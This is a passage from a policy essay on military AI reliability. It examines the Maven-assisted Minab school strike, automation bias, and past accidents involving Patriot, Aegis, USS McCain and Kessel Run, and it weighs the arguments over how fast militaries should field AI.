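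The gain in speed was large. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the strikes in Iran. Accuracy is harder to establish. Air Force Times also cites figures published in 2024 that put Maven at about 60 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven has changed a lot since then, and those figures do not measure the accuracy of the strikes in Iran.

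### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike with two cruise missiles killed 157 people, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other death counts range from 168 to 175. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

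The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. Satellite images had for years shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the military's main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst's note went unseen because the relevant computer systems did not share information.

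The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so claims about the cause need sorting by how well anyone has supported them.

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A US strike hit the school | UN mission; preliminary military inquiry, as described to reporters | A finding, though Washington has not formally accepted it |
| The military's records still listed the site as a base | Several news organisations' sources inside the government | Well supported, but unpublished |
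| Commanders ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence | Three people who spoke to CNN | Allegation |
| Maven included the site in its recommendations for the first day | People involved in the review who spoke to Bloomberg | Allegation, with detail |
| Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | The same people | Allegation |
| Claude picked out the school | Speculation after the strike | No published evidence |

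The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published early confirmation from two people that the military's first findings pointed to its own strike and probably to an intelligence error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports the warnings to recheck old intelligence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) is the source for the two claims about Maven, and it notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Pentagon officials also say that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide. This is probably correct, but it does not address the allegation that people decided too quickly based on Maven's recommendations.

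### Whether slower targeting would have spared the school

Outdated records have misled people even when AI was not involved. Unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed human error. Semafor points out that a reviewer with the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military, unless they compared new satellite photographs with earlier ones. Lawfare also argues that the department is at fault, not its use of AI, and cites the 2021 strike in Afghanistan in which US forces misidentified their target and killed ten civilians.

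So removing Maven and keeping the same database would not by itself have saved the school, but more time might have. According to EconoTimes, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which they connected to staff cuts. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that top commanders had all advised Hegseth in 2025 to keep the civilian-protection programme, and that he cut it anyway. By August 2026, the department was considering restoring part of it.

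Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to compare old and new images of a target and search public sources for a school or hospital. Reviewing a thousand targets would then take 500 hours, or 21 people working for 24 hours. Fewer reviewers would be needed if planners prepared the list weeks ahead. On this estimate, the US military could have checked every target properly and kept nearly all of Maven's speed. It lacked either the reviewers or a rule that sent targets to them.

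Software could have helped too. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which now flags inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and helps analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the main databases. These changes support the view that users find faults quickly and engineers repair them quickly, but they came after the strike, and analysts had noticed this kind of error years before.

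Maven's use in Iran was premature, by the definition used for the older weapons, if commanders relied on its lists without knowing how old the underlying records were. The leaked accounts suggest they did, and the unpublished inquiry could confirm or refute this. In Somalia, where US forces tried early versions of the technology, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm. The article reports that harm rose when Maven arrived, but the timing alone does not show that the software caused the rise.

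### Who trusts the machine too much

Staff at Central Command allegedly trusted Maven too much, an error known as automation bias, which the Army had also found among Patriot crews. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They could change their answer after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

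People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too heavily, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

The participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong, so the experiment cannot show how often an officer in a war would defer to Maven. Its results still suggest a problem for a military that gives everyone AI at once, because a short introductory course could move people from wariness to overconfidence. The department would have to keep training them to get past that stage.

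### How learned systems fail differently

Many lessons from Patriot and Aegis also apply to these newer systems. At Minab, as with the RAF Tornado in 2003, people apparently acted on a wrong label that a machine had passed on, and lacked the time or information to question it. That failure can happen whether or not the software learned its behaviour from data.

After the Tornado shootdown, investigators could read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile and see that they were too broad. An image-recognition model has no written criteria to narrow. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and retraining it to fix one mistake can change how it classifies other images. Brookings also stresses the training data, quoting the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, who says a battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample engineers use to build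 and check a system.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) adds that an error in one model repeats at every post that uses it, whereas in 2003 the failure lay in a single battery. The second half of that is doubtful, because the loose missile criteria were in Patriot's software and not in one crew's copy. The first half is right, and it affects how much comfort anyone should take from agreement. Suppose 50 command posts each have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a certain friendly truck for an enemy one. If their errors are independent, it is almost impossible for all 50 to be wrong together. If all 50 run the same model on the same image, that happens 1 per cent of the time, and the posts will appear to confirm one another. (The article's own example, an allied convoy that narrowly escapes a strike, is hypothetical.)

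Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer is weak evidence that a model is reliable. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 97 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get five tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time (0.97^5). Asking several times and taking the majority answer removes most errors of this kind. But if a model misreads the same image every time, repetition only makes the wrong answer look more reliable, so someone has to check it against a different source.

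Patriot's operators had years to learn how it behaved, even if the Army trained them badly. A department that wants new models within 30 days of release gives its users much less time. A new model may be better on average and still fail on images that the old one handled correctly, so a test of the old model, or what an officer had learned about when to doubt it, may no longer apply.

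## Whether haste, complexity, training or procurement caused the accidents

Whether faster adoption would make military AI safer depends partly on why the older systems failed. The remedy is to slow down if armed forces fielded those systems too early, but it may be to speed up if faults lasted for years because armed forces were slow to listen to users.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

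Haste is the simplest explanation. A team with a deadline knows or suspects that something is wrong and goes ahead anyway. If haste caused an accident, the records should contain a schedule, a warning and a decision to ignore the warning, and using a delay to make repairs would have prevented the accident.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however careful their owners are. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that a small failure spreads before anyone can step in. Ten parts can form 45 pairs and 100 parts can form 4,950, so testers cannot try every combination. Perrow thought that reorganising could not solve this, because tightly coupled systems need central control but complex ones need decisions by people on the spot who understand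 the equipment. If he is right, investigators should mostly find coincidences like the one in 1979, when American warning computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack after training data entered the live system at the same time as a brief circuit failure.

Researchers who studied nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers were more hopeful, because crews there run dangerous machinery with few accidents. The researchers call these crews high-reliability organisations and credit habits such as deferring to whoever knows most and learning from small failures. On this view, accidents should happen mainly to crews with poor training or too little rest, and a better crew should do well with the same machine.

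Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that both schools start too late because they look only at what armed forces do with software after receiving it. He blames "waterfall" procurement, in which officials fix the requirements first and contractors then design, build and test the software in sequence. Users join near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding thinks this causes accidents because designers produce confusing controls, miss dangers that a user would have spotted, and leave known faults in place when it is too late to fix them. His theory predicts that the important mistakes happened years before the accident and that someone could have foreseen the result.

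### How well Ding's evidence supports his theory

Ding traced the history of four cases: USS Vincennes, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, a collision at sea and an airlift. He used official records, an archive of discussions about computer failures, and his own interviews with engineers and officials. He chose accidents that other scholars treat as standard examples of complexity or poor training, which makes them a harder test of his theory. The best evidence for the theory would be a known fault that came from how contractors developed the software, did not make the system more complex and could not have been overcome with training.

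Patriot's tendency to misidentify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles comes closest, because tests had revealed it before the war. But Ding also says that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much. This is doubtful, because another Patriot crew in the same war checked a target's flight data and did not fire on a second Navy jet.

Ding's Vincennes evidence is more complicated than it first seems, because the contractor did have a former user on its staff. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing, had used similar systems in combat. In a footnote, Ding reports that Jaffe's managers had some sound objections. The screen had little room, operators already had a lot to read, and the width of the radar beam could have made the reading unreliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the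 feature. Jaffe blamed the Navy for sending senior project officers who had never operated such systems. Early feedback therefore helps only if it comes from the right users and someone is required to act on it.

Ding concedes that several causes overlap in each accident, that all his cases are American because he could get interviews and records there, and that even closely involved users cannot predict every situation. A larger problem is that he does not compare these systems with waterfall projects that worked safely. Suppose nine in ten large military software projects of the period used the waterfall model (an invented share). Even if the model had no effect on safety, three accidents picked at random would then all involve it 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

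Waterfall procurement is also hard to separate from haste. Hawley, the Army psychologist whose work Ding relies on for Patriot, describes an "irreversible waterfall" and says managers keep to it because their superiors judge them mainly on schedule and funding. A programme can run slowly for years and then become rushed when a late test exposes a fault that can't be fixed without missing a deadline. Ding quotes government auditors who found in 1983 that the Army had pushed ahead with Patriot production "even though test results identified major problems". Ding presents this as evidence about procurement, but it is equally good evidence of haste.

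Hawley draws on both theories without choosing between them. He calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, and he also says that Patriot units fell short of being high-reliability organisations.

### The USS McCain collision

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore. According to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, ten sailors died, 48 were injured and the destroyer suffered over $100 million in damage. The destroyer returned to operations in June 2020 (Naval Safety Command).

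McCain had a new touch-screen system for controlling steering and speed. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica in 2019, report that the Navy wanted to run a destroyer's bridge with as few as three sailors. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2008, the first destroyer sailed with the system in 2011, and McCain received it in 2016. The system gave so many false alarms about the steering that the captain, Alfredo Sanchez, stopped trusting it and often ran it in a backup mode with less automation. In the normal mode, sailors at two stations had to confirm any transfer of steering between them. Backup mode let a sailor at one station take control without that confirmation, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

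That morning, Sanchez told the helmsman to keep the steering and hand control of the ship's speed to the sailor beside him. Somebody also transferred the steering, though all three sailors involved denied it. The helmsman turned the wheel, nothing happened, and at 5:20:39 he called out that he had lost steering. Nobody noticed the small green text on his screen that named the station in control.

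The transfer had also unlinked the controls for the two propellers. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, only the left propeller slowed, and the right one turned the ship to the left. Officers saw the rudder at zero and could not understand why the ship was turning. Sailors at the stern then took over the steering by pressing a red button. A sailor on the bridge pressed an identical button, thinking it would send control to the stern, but it returned control to the bridge before the tanker hit the ship at 5:23:58.

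Each of the four explanations fits part of this sequence. It resembles a normal accident, because several small errors combined within 200 seconds. But the Navy already knew about weaknesses in how the system transferred steering and thrust, which its own investigators called "known vulnerabilities", and had not clearly explained them to crews.

The case for poor training is stronger. The NTSB found that the probable cause was weak Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The U.S. Navy found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering failure. According to Miller and colleagues, the petty officer who trained the helmsman had received at most an hour of instruction. They also note that two months earlier USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer from the same fleet, had collided with a cargo ship, killing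 seven sailors. Fitzgerald did not have the new system, so touch screens cannot explain that collision.

Ding accepts that the crew needed more training but asks why the controls were so easy to misuse. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts about the modernisation. When it surveyed crews after the accident, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical throttles. The NTSB found that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely, although the steering had not malfunctioned.

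Ding adds that Sanchez's use of backup mode counts against the high-reliability school, which values experienced people who work around the rules. This objection is weak because the school recommends deferring to people who understand the system, and Sanchez did not know which safeguard he had removed.

The U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) gives a reason to doubt that procurement alone produced the bad controls. It found that the Navy designed ships' combat information centres through a disciplined process but modernised their bridges piecemeal, with separate offices responsible for separate equipment. The Navy was judging its own work, and the displays in the Vincennes's combat information centre had been poor. But if the finding is right, the same service could design one room well and another badly, depending on whether anyone was in charge of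 the whole room.

The review also found that rising demand for ships in the western Pacific led commanders and crews to "rationalize shortcuts under pressure". Earlier voyages had gone well, which made the shortcuts look safe. Over two years, the fleet rescheduled, cancelled or shortened 16 of 34 planned maintenance periods. The Navy was hurrying ships to sea, as a retired captain says it did with USS Gettysburg, though it had spent nine years on the navigation system.

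Repeated improvements did not solve the problem either. Miller and colleagues explain that Northrop Grumman kept changing the system, so the controls differed from ship to ship and sailors had to relearn them when they changed ships. Some of McCain's crew had come from a cruiser without the system and had never trained on it properly.

### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift

Ding's fourth case, Kessel Run, is a success. It is a US Air Force unit that writes software alongside the people who use it. Its commander, Colonel Brian Beachkofski, tells its history in *Making the Kessel Run* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2022).

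In 2016, staff at the air operations centre in Qatar were planning refuelling flights with magnets and marker pens on a whiteboard. A programme to modernise the centre's software had begun ten years earlier, but its estimated development cost had doubled to $745 million and it had not delivered any code for use. A small team then worked with the planners to build a refuelling tool in four months for $1 million. A job that had taken six people eight hours now took three hours. The Air Force cancelled the older programme in 2017.

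During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, planners used another Kessel Run tool, Slapshot, to give each aircraft a precise time to land and take off. The number of missions rose tenfold within days, and on 24 August the tool stopped loading properly. Beachkofski calls this a "known risk". The team had built Slapshot for normal traffic and had put off until the following summer the work needed to handle just over five times as much. Even if the team had finished that work early, it might not have been enough for a tenfold rise.

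A liaison officer in Qatar reported the problem at 2:49 a.m. Boston time. The software crashed completely at 8:28, but by 4:06 that afternoon engineers had added computing power, changed the display to show fewer missions at once, and confirmed with users that it worked. *Kessel Run’s SlapShot saves lives*, an Air Force article by Coleman, reports that loading times fell from between three and six minutes to about three seconds, though it dates the failure a day earlier.

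Ding argues that close contact with users made this repair possible and that a waterfall project could not have managed it. He is probably right about the repair, but the case is weak evidence about accidents. Nobody has shown that the airlift would otherwise have had an accident, and the old programme caused none either, because it delivered nothing. The detailed accounts also come from Kessel Run's own staff. Ding acknowledges that he is judging from a single mission and that the stakes were lower, since a planning error might have left an aircraft without fuel support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He also doubts that constant updating would suit nuclear command and control.

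Kessel Run had fielded software with a known fault, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. In Kessel Run's case, though, everyone could see that the page was not loading, no aircraft crashed as a result, and engineers were ready to help. Users had also accepted some risk. According to Katz and Ising (2021), a request for the wider set of tools that includes Slapshot said users wanted to field and test it "even if we expect some initial pain". Kessel Run delivered the tools three weeks later.

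Independent testing has not kept up with deployment. AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East, replaced its centre's old planning system with Kessel Run's software in November 2022. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center*, in the office's report for the 2024 fiscal year, noted that the upgrades still had no approved test strategy. Users could easily see that Slapshot had failed, but a test might find errors that leave the screen looking normal.

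### The cases compared

The table leaves out the F-15Es lost over Kuwait, the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz and the school at Minab, because investigators have not published the causes.

| Case | Years in service | Who knew of the fault | What the machine did | What people did | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Stark, 1987 | 7 (Phalanx gun) | The crew knew of several defects | Stayed in stand-by | Failed to switch it on | Training and organisation |
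| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 5 (Aegis) | An engineer had criticised the display | Recorded a climb but did not display the trend | Reported a dive and fired | Procurement, and a hurried new use |
| Dhahran, 1991 | 7 (Patriot), but weeks against this missile | The project office, for two weeks | Searched the wrong place | Sent a vague warning | Poor contact between users and engineers |
| RAF Tornado, 2003 | 19 | Army testers | Labelled a jet as a missile | Trusted the label and fired | Procurement and training |
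| Navy F/A-18, 2003 | 19 | Testers knew of false labels, but nobody seems to have foreseen the launch | Fired once a launcher was ready | Readied launchers without meaning to fire | Normal accident |
| USS McCain, 2017 | 6 in the fleet, 1 on this ship | The Navy | Let one station take the steering | Lost track of who was steering | Training, with poor design |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | About 2 | Some Boeing engineers | Pushed the nose down | Could not regain control | Haste |
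| Slapshot, 2021 | Under 2 | Its developers | Stopped loading | Repaired it in a day | Haste, but with a quick remedy |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Under 2 since modernisation | Some operators | Lost friendly IFF replies | Took silence as hostile and fired | Training and organisation |

In every case, somebody knew about at least part of the problem. This counts against Perrow's theory as a general explanation, but less than it might seem, because investigators look for warnings after an accident and most large systems have long lists of reported faults that never hurt anyone. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's theory best, because automatic mode and launchers in standby were dangerous only in combination.

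Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose research on software accidents Ding draws on, gives another reason not to blame design alone. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, she wrote that social and organisational factors are at least as important as technical ones in well-investigated disasters. The table fits that view, since the same equipment often gave better results when people had better information or more practice.

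### What this means for the dispute over speed

"Fast" can mean fielding a system soon after the project starts or repairing it soon after a user complains, and the two do not always go together. McCain's navigation system took years to reach the ship and was then slow to change. Boeing raced to field the MAX but could have fixed its software before certification without abandoning the project.

Advocates of speed can reasonably cite the Tornado and the display on Vincennes. Letting experienced crews try the software early, and acting on what they found, might have saved the Tornado and the airliner that Vincennes shot down, whereas more years of the same procurement would not have. The 737 MAX supports the critics of speed, because Boeing's commercial promises gave the company a reason to keep a design that its own staff had questioned.

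Dhahran, McCain, Gettysburg and Slapshot each provide some support for both sides. Quicker repairs would have helped in each case, but someone had also put the system into use, or kept it in use, with a fault that others knew about. Stark doesn't support either side much, because the gun needed an operator more than new software.

Quick changes can also cause accidents. The order to keep Patriot launchers in standby contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown, and a wartime update may have led to the failure at Dhahran. Militaries therefore need to test each change before using it in combat, even if the test takes only a day.

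A programme can also call its work iterative when it isn't. The Department of Defense's *SWAP Study* (2019) describes one that used "waterfall with sprints". Its sprints, which should be short cycles of work, lasted six to nine months, and testing came after delivery.

Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum follows Ding's advice on quick feedback from users but not on repeated testing. It also relies on commercial models, and Ding warns that the cost of building military users' feedback into off-the-shelf products may be prohibitive. Developers can quickly change the screens and instructions around a language model when a soldier complains. But a company has already trained the model itself for a general market by the time soldiers use it, so users are still involved only at the end of that part's development.

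## Whether an unreliable system leaves its owner worse off

An unreliable weapon takes away a military's advantage only if several things happen in turn. Its errors must cause losses, and the losses must make people distrust it. Commanders must then restrict it, or crews must ignore it. Finally, the military must suffer from not using it, as when an enemy missile hits a base the weapon would have defended.

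### From an error to a lost advantage

Patriot crews killed three airmen by mistake in 2003, and USS Gettysburg destroyed a jet worth about $60 million by mistake in 2024. But American forces could absorb these losses, and none changed the course of a campaign.

The evidence that errors destroy trust is good, though it comes mostly from individual accounts, such as the report that Patriot officers stopped believing their screens after their battery shot down a Navy jet. Paul Scharre studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), he calls the lost trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns and writes that the US military effectively took Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. This agrees with Hawley's account of the Air Force withdrawing the crews' authority to fire, but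 Scharre gives no source, so it may not be independent confirmation.

Errors do not always lead to restrictions. The Navy kept relying on Aegis after the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns, and airlines returned to Boeing after a crisis that cost it nearly $19 billion. Patriot in 2003 is the only clear case in which commanders took a weapon largely out of use. No more enemy missiles came after that, so no case shows the full sequence of error, restriction and harm to the owner. The harm remains a reasonable prediction.

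Kane and Chaudhry expect the same sequence with language models, writing that "systems operators don't trust get bypassed in the field" (*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). Their precedent is Patriot, however, and they give no example of troops bypassing a language model. At least one senior commander does make trust a condition of use. Admiral Frank Bradley said people must have confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (Washington Examiner, *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military*, 2026).

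An unreliable system can also do harm because people keep trusting it. Nobody restricts it, so it can make the same error again.

### Fielding now or a year from now

Michael Horowitz, who ran the automation-bias experiment with Lauren Kahn, is a political scientist and former Pentagon official. In *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), he suggests asking of any new military AI, "What was doing the job before, and how good was it?" A system that makes many errors may still be worth using if the people or machines it replaces make more.

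Suppose an army can field a new air-defence system today with a known fault, or wait a year while engineers repair it. Either way, the army will have the repaired version in the second year. The numbers in this example are invented.

- The enemy fires 100 missiles a year at the area. The old defence stops 30 of them, and the new one would stop 80.
- Using the system in combat teaches the army enough for the repaired version to stop another 10 missiles in the second year.
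- Friendly aircraft fly past the system 60,000 times in the first year.
- Shooting down a friendly jet does as much harm as letting five missiles through.
- Each shootdown makes commanders wary of the repaired version too. They restrict it, and five more missiles get through in the second year.

Fielding the system now stops 50 extra missiles in the first year and 10 in the second, a gain of 60. Each shootdown does as much harm as failing to stop 10 missiles, half from losing the jet and half from the restrictions. Six shootdowns cancel out the gain, so fielding the system early leaves the army worse off if the system shoots down more than one friendly aircraft in every 10,000 passes. If commanders trusted the repaired version despite the accidents, the army could tolerate 12 shootdowns, or one in every 5,000 passes.

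The table varies the number of missiles and friendly aircraft. As before, learning saves 10 per cent of the second year's missiles, and each shootdown lets 5 per cent of them through. The last column assumes that the faulty system shoots down one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 passes.

| Missiles a year | Friendly passes in the first year | Error rate at which fielding now stops paying | Net effect of fielding now, in missiles |
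|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 6 worse |
| 100 | 60,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 better |
| 500 | 60,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 210 better |
| 100 | 180,000 | 1 in 30,000 | 30 worse |
| 20 | 6,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 10 better |

The same faulty system is worth fielding in three of these situations but not in the other two. Iraq in 2003 was most like the top row, with few missiles and crowded skies. The United Arab Emirates faced about 200 ballistic missiles in one week of 2026. The people who decide when to field a weapon seldom know which kind of war it will be used in.

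The example leaves out restrictions during the first year because they would not by themselves turn a gain into a loss. A battery that is barred from firing can't stop missiles or hit friendly jets. Restrictions cause a separate loss when they outlast the fault, because the army then gets less from a system that works. It is unclear whether Patriot's long-lasting restrictions caused this loss, because errors like those of 2003 were still occurring in tests in 2017.

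In his January memorandum, Hegseth tells the Department of War to "weaponize learning speed". In the main example, doubling what the army learns raises the number of shootdowns it can tolerate from six to seven. Learning would matter more if the army expected to use the system for decades, or if combat exposed a fault that no test could.

If nobody repairs the fault during the year's delay, the army fields the same system later and has gone without the 50 interceptions. Congress authorised three measures to improve the Pentagon's AI testing and oversight, including a test environment and an evaluation team. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the department had missed all three deadlines and established none of the measures.

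A count of missiles also leaves out some kinds of harm, such as shooting down a civilian airliner or accidentally starting a war.

### Objections to the evidence

The best-known cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can show how a failure happens and what harm it does, but not how often failures happen. They also tend to leave out the harm done by not fielding a weapon, because nobody investigates the death of a soldier whom that weapon might have saved. USS Stark is a rare exception because the unused gun was on board.

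In most of the cases, it is also unknown how many times the system could have made the same error and did not. Without that number, nobody can use a real error rate in a comparison like the one above. This weakens Hegseth's position as much as his critics', since he claims that slowness is the greater risk. Current systems have the same problem. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications in the Iran war were correct.

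Testers could supply some of the missing numbers. To be 95 per cent confident that a system errs less than once in 10,000 passes, they need about 30,000 consecutive passes without an error (0.9999^30,000 is about 5 per cent). They could not fly that many at a test range, but a battery could track ordinary air traffic with its launchers disconnected while testers counted how often the software marked an aircraft as a target. At 60,000 passes a year, the test would take six months. It would not show how the software behaves under jamming or during a real attack, so the army would still need exercises.

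Some decisions look bad even after allowing for hindsight, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that tilts its rotors to take off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of vortex ring state, in which a descending rotor loses lift in its own downwash. In April 2000 an Osprey entered this state and crashed, killing 19 service members. The case shows that the risk was avoidable, but it doesn't show that a crash was likely, because nobody has counted the programmes that skipped tests and had no crash.

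The hardest objection to answer is that the United States won the campaigns in which Patriot failed. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* credits high-technology weapons with helping the coalition win the 1991 ground campaign in 100 hours. In 2003, American forces took Baghdad within three weeks of invading. A defender of the claim can reply that Iraq was too weak to exploit the mistakes, and that a stronger enemy would have attacked while Patriot was out of use. That is a plausible prediction, but the cases don't test it. They show that unreliable automation can harm its owner, but none shows that it decided a war.

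Victory is also a poor test of whether faster AI benefits its owner. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Maven's faster targeting has not brought strategic success in Iran.

### Danzig, Scharre and Horowitz on safety and competition

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, warned in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that "superiority is not synonymous with security." A military with better weapons may deter deliberate attacks, but deterrence doesn't prevent accidents. Danzig expects complex, opaque new technologies to produce accidents, unforeseen interactions and opportunities for sabotage. He also expects rivals to copy them quickly and handle them less carefully. A country that gains superiority may therefore face more accidents, including those of other countries.

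Danzig thinks nobody can reliably estimate these risks. If he is right, a military cannot calculate in advance the error rate at which fielding a system early leaves it worse off. He advises planning for accidents and designing systems that recover from them. This is good advice because it reduces the damage from failures whatever the error rate turns out to be. But he goes too far in finding "little and declining benefit" in keeping humans in the loop, since one Patriot crew spared a friendly jet in 2003, though only because it had time to check.

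Scharre argues that competition can cause a "race to the bottom on safety", in which each country cuts its testing because it fears that others will field AI first. In Foreign Affairs (2019), he ranks the danger of everyone rushing unsafe AI into use above the danger of falling behind. Militaries are prone to this because they accept accidents as part of their work. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members. With new technology, leaders also do not know what risks they are accepting. Scharre points out that nobody at the Pentagon decided that the Osprey was worth 30 deaths in development, because nobody knew that so many people would die.

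Militaries have a strong reason to resist such a race, because their own troops depend on the weapons. But slow procurement doesn't prevent haste. The F-35 took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. In 2026, Scharre wrote for CNAS that the Pentagon's strategy "rightly focuses on speed", and that its methods for making sure AI works must catch up. He blames slow adoption on bureaucracy and military culture, not on ethical rules.

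Horowitz is more optimistic. He expects the risks to fall as people learn what a new technology can do. He also told the Texas National Security Review that people can presume military AI basically works, because systems that don't work "won't get fielded". Patriot is a strong counterexample. The Army had 19 years to learn from experience with it, yet went to war in 2003 with software that had misclassified aircraft in tests. Horowitz's argument also depends on independent testing, which the Pentagon has cut. Kane and Chaudhry report that the testing office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

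Horowitz thinks the United States moves too slowly far more often than too quickly. He wants it to expand the uses of AI already shown to work, and he sees a failed prototype as a sign that the system is working. All three men want the United States to adopt AI, and none of them would defend fielding a weapon before anyone knows how it fails.

### The case that delay is the greater danger

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, makes the best recent argument for starting early. In peacetime, military culture, bureaucracy and a weak industrial base slow the adoption of AI. A major war with a country such as China would remove many of these obstacles but might leave no time to benefit. To use autonomous drones in large numbers, the United States would need factories, parts that do not come from China, and new doctrine, training and supply chains. As an example of how slowly the Army changes,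 Steckler notes that it took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

In the worked example, this makes learning much more valuable. An army that waits loses a year of interceptions and may enter the war with people who don't know how to use the system. The argument is convincing about factories, training and experiments, but it is a weaker reason to let an unreliable system decide when to fire, because crews can practise with it in peacetime while its launchers are switched off.

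Fast fielding has also worked. In summer 2025 the US military gave a small company, SpektreWorks, a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. It used the drone in combat less than a year later. India deployed its Akashteer air-defence network in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* credits the early deployment with a short-term advantage but finds that military doctrine lagged behind.

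In a debate described in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending current policy argued that an imperfect strategy today beats a perfect one tomorrow, because technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk. But militaries can keep testing AI without waiting for perfection. Steckler would modernise testing rather than gut it, because he thinks gutting it could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using AI.

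Much of the delay also has little to do with testing whether a system works. Kane and Chaudhry report that certifying software as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months. They propose letting AI models onto networks provisionally and continuing to check their security, while still requiring an independent accuracy test before anyone uses them for targeting. This would save far more time than skipping the accuracy test. Removing rules has not guaranteed speed either, since the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

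### Chinese doubts about unreliable AI

Articles in Chinese journals describe worries about unreliable military AI, although the argument for speed often assumes that China will field AI with fewer worries. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) examined 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. The writers feared that untrustworthy systems could attack friendly forces and civilians, set off or escalate wars, and perform poorly in combat. Some expected soldiers to use such systems badly or refuse to use them. American critics also link unreliability to disuse.

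The Chinese authors also criticised their country's testing. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training AI, and its exercises may not resemble real fighting. Most thought the United States was ahead. They may not have known about secret programmes, and censorship may have removed other views. Bresnick does not claim that these authors influence policy.

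The Chinese military's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, now says more often that people must stay in charge. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles in 2018 that gave human commanders the final authority over AI-enabled operations, and 153 in 2025. Much of this increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, since the share of its AI articles taking this position rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent. The counts measure what the military is willing to say in public, which may differ from what its officers believe.

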